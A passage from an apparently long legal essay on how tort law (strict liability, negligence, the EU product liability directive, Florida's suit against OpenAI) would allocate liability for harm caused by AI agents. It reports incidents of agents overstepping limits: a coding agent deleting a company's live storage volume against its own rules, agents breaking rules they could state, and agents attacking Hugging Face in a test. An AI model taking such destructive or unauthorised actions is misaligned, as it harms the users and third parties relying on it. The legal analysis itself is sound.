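When the injurer sells something, strict liability reduces the activity by raising its price. In Shavell's example, taxi drivers raise their fares to cover what they owe injured pedestrians, and people take fewer taxis. A strictly liable developer would likewise charge more for its agent, and customers would use it for fewer tasks.

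The rental firms were customers of PocketOS, the company that harmed them. Shavell's conclusion about customers depends on whether they know how much risk remains when a supplier is careful. If they do, they treat that risk as part of the price, and negligence works as well as strict liability. If they underestimate it, they buy too much under negligence. A rental firm probably has no idea whether its software supplier lets an agent work near live bookings, so this case favors strict liability.

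Victims can also affect the risk, for instance by keeping their own copy of next week's bookings. Shavell proves that no rule based on the two sides' care and the harm done can then lead both to choose the right amount of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss to do so. Strict liability is the better choice if limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. That seems likely here, since having rental firms rent out fewer cars would be a bad way to reduce lost bookings.

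### The case for keeping fault

Shavell assumes in his model that nobody minds risk, that courts cost nothing to run and that it does not matter who ends up with the money. The first assumption fits small deployers poorly. Anysphere can spread the cost of one accident over all its customers, while a company the size of PocketOS might go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid.

Insurance would help with this. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil would require AI companies to carry liability insurance in proportion to the potentially dangerous capabilities of their models. For a small deployer, an insurer would have to look at credentials and backups instead. A lower premium might persuade a company that had ignored every warning to give its agent a token with narrow permissions. But some small companies would find the premiums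 too high and give up useful agents.

Strict liability can also discourage deployments that mainly benefit other people. Suppose a community clinic uses an agent to rearrange appointments. The agent saves the clinic $5,000 a year and spares patients $100,000 worth of illness by getting them seen sooner. It also causes patients $10,000 of harm through mistakes that no reasonable precaution would prevent. The net gain is $95,000, but a strictly liable clinic would lose $5,000 and switch the agent off. Under negligence, the clinic would not have to pay for those mistakes, so it would keep the agent.

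Herbosch calls this benefit externalization and considers it one of the few ways in which AI challenges existing law. Herbosch otherwise finds that AI largely resembles traditional products, and favours adjusting negligence and product liability over replacing them. One adjustment would make developers' liability stricter by classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which an American seller is liable however careful it was. A claimant who alleges a design defect usually has to prove more.

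Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence as the main basis for claims against the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most agents run. Negligence takes better account of benefits to others, and it covers conduct that does not involve selling a defective product, such as using a model only internally or failing to protect it from theft. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a claim based on a product sold to customers would fit that case badly.

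Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree more deeply about how much tort law can do. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replies to an article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until meaningful regulation arrived. Weil argues that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers create risks for others without paying for them.

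In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan answers that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. Society depends heavily on developers to discover those risks. He therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to examine frontier AI before it causes harm.

Strict liability partly answers this objection. A developer that must pay whether or not it knew of a danger cannot save money by staying ignorant, and it may save a great deal by finding the danger early. But its findings could help a claimant prove that the product was defective or that the company deserves punishment, so it still has some incentive not to investigate.

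### English law

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the Taskforce's statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately and gives strict liability a small role. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but as A&O Shearman explains, the Taskforce thinks the Act will generally cover AI only when it is part of a physical product. In July 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, announced that it would review how the Act treats pure software.

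This distinction can produce odd results. If the drug wholesaler Alder had bought refrigeration units with a built-in agent, a patient who fell ill from spoiled insulin might have a claim under the Act against the manufacturer. If Alder had bought the agent as an online service, the same patient would probably have to prove negligence.

The Taskforce expects negligence claims to succeed more easily against the companies closest to the accident than against the developer of the underlying model. It thinks a foundation model developer is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable uses of a general-purpose model. A professional who fails to oversee an AI system's output, however, is likely to be negligent, and one who fails to use AI may be negligent if a competent colleague would have used it. A claimant could use similar reasoning to argue that a deployer was negligent for not running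 an available check before the agent acted.

None of this is an argument that negligence is the better rule. The Taskforce describes current law and takes no position on reform, as Pinsent Masons noted of the draft.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) ends the distinction between hardware and software by treating software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It also treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

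The new directive applies to products that first reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. But a substantial modification can make an existing product count as new, so a major update in 2027 could bring an agent that first went on sale in 2025 under the new directive.

A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. Listing every conceivable danger in a warning does not make a defective product safe.

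The directive also makes proof easier. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer does not comply. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

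These rules would not have compensated the victims at PocketOS, even if the agent had reached the European market after the deadline. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for lost data that they use professionally, which excludes PocketOS and its rental firms. The drivers lost time and money, which the directive covers only if the loss follows from an injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data. A family could claim if an agent deleted the only copies of its photographs, but probably not if a free backup restored them.

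The directive also does not normally apply to deployers. It covers manufacturers, the makers of defective components and, in some circumstances, importers and distributors. A company that substantially modifies a product and puts it into service counts as a manufacturer, but giving an agent some instructions and a token would probably not be enough.

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims sue careless deployers by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU AI Act does not address private-law liability, as the Taskforce points out in SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026). Someone who sues a deployer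 in Europe therefore relies mainly on national law, which usually requires proof of fault.

### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

American claimants often plead negligence and strict liability together. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against OpenAI's companies and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and violence and that OpenAI marketed it as safe. Four of its ten counts are for negligence, gross negligence, strict liability for defective design and strict liability for failure to warn.

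In the negligence count, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to design a safe product, test it adequately and warn of its risks. In the design count, it alleges that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, that its dangers outweigh its benefits and that OpenAI could have adopted a safer design. But some of the alternatives it lists are changes in the company's conduct, such as carrying out the safety testing that OpenAI's scientists recommended and keeping its safety research teams.

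Both strict liability counts also allege that OpenAI "knew or should have known" that its product would cause these harms. The state could therefore use much of the same evidence to prove all four counts.

This overlap is common in American law. The *Restatement*'s volume on product liability treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. A jury applying that test has to weigh much the same costs and benefits as one applying the Hand formula. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2020) calls strict product liability a "zombie regime" and rejects the idea that it removes the need to show blame.

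The gross negligence count comes closest to the claim that some AI systems call for a higher standard. The state alleges that OpenAI owed a "heightened duty of care" because of the great danger ChatGPT posed, not because of anything ChatGPT could recognise or explain.

### Whether a safer design was feasible

An agent's understanding can help a claimant who has to identify a safer design. If a court overlooked the rule on financial loss and let PocketOS bring a design claim against Anysphere, PocketOS would argue that Cursor should have held the deletion until a person confirmed it. Anysphere might reply that a fixed list of dangerous commands could never include every hosting company's way of deleting a volume.

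In its reply to Crane, the agent applied a rule about git to a storage volume. If a model can extend a rule this way before a command runs, Cursor did not need a complete list. It could have had a model review unfamiliar commands and refer the destructive ones to a person.

PocketOS would still have to prove this by having an expert rerun the agent. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce likewise sees a role for simulations that compare different guardrails to prove causation. PocketOS would also have to show that the review was practical in April 2026. Anthropic made its own check the default that August, but under the EU directive a product is not defective just because a better one comes out later.

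PocketOS would not need any of this evidence against Railway. The 48-hour delay on deletions made through Railway's dashboard shows that Railway could have delayed other deletions too.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The court must consider the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so what the company itself knew does not matter. Member states may withdraw this defence for particular types of product.

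As with foreseeability, much depends on how generally the court describes the defect. If the court describes it as the agent breaking rules it can state, developers can test for it. Tang et al. and Li et al. published evidence of this problem in 2025, so a developer that released an agent with the same weakness in 2027 could hardly claim it was undiscoverable.

The defence would be stronger if the agent could not identify the hazard even when an expert showed it the command, and if no existing test had revealed the problem. Even then, the developer would have to prove that people could not have found the defect by other means.

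### The claimant's own carelessness

The EU directive and most American states allow a victim's fault to reduce the damages even when the defendant's carefulness is irrelevant. In PocketOS's imagined claim, Anysphere would argue that PocketOS left a powerful token in a file the agent could read. PocketOS would reply that Cursor advertised guardrails and that its own rules prohibited the agent from guessing. If the court valued the loss at $50,000 and put 40% of the responsibility on PocketOS, PocketOS would recover $30,000.

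What PocketOS knew about the agent could change that percentage. The percentage would probably be higher if Crane had already seen the agent break a rule and then explain the breach. The court would therefore still have to decide how careful a reasonable deployer would have been, even though PocketOS was the claimant and Anysphere was strictly liable.

### Recourse between developer and deployer

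Suppose the directive covered Alder's agent and a patient fell ill after the agent switched off the refrigeration. If the agent was defective, the patient could recover full compensation from the developer. Alder's carelessness would not reduce the amount, because the directive does not let a manufacturer pay less when a third party's act also contributed to the harm.

The developer could then try to recover part of the money from Alder under national law. It might say that Alder had switched off a built-in review that would have caught the command. Alder might reply that the review blocked so much legitimate work that nobody could use it. To divide the loss, the court would have to decide whether the agent could have recognised the hazard, how much legitimate work the review would have blocked and which company should have made it work. These are the same questions as in the original negligence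 argument, although the patient would already have been paid.

Contracts will settle many of these disputes. The directive prevents a developer from limiting what it owes the patient, but the developer can still agree with Alder on how to share the cost. A&O Shearman warns that companies like Anysphere, which build products on other companies' models, may be caught in a "squeezed middle", where their customers hold them responsible for losses they cannot pass on to the model's developer.

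### Punitive damages

American courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually for malice or a conscious disregard of danger. Florida reserves the right to seek them in its gross negligence count and both strict liability counts.

Conscious disregard has to be the company's, so a claimant can't prove it just by presenting an agent's explanation, even if the agent could state the rule it broke. If the company's staff had read five such explanations in a year and left the agent's access unchanged, the earlier ones would be strong evidence against the company.

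Weil would award punitive damages for a different purpose and without requiring malice or recklessness. Some AI disasters could be so large that no company could pay for them, so the threat of paying compensation afterwards does not deter developers enough. Weil would therefore make developers pay for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.

Suppose releasing a system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, for an expected loss of $100 million. Suppose it also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. To make the developer take the whole $100 million into account, a court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident.

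These figures are invented, and real courts would struggle to estimate either probability. An agent's understanding could inform the estimate. If tests show that a system acts harmfully even when it can identify the danger, more knowledge is unlikely to prevent a larger accident. If it stops whenever it recognises a danger, the developer has a better argument that the accident was an isolated failure and that the award should be smaller.
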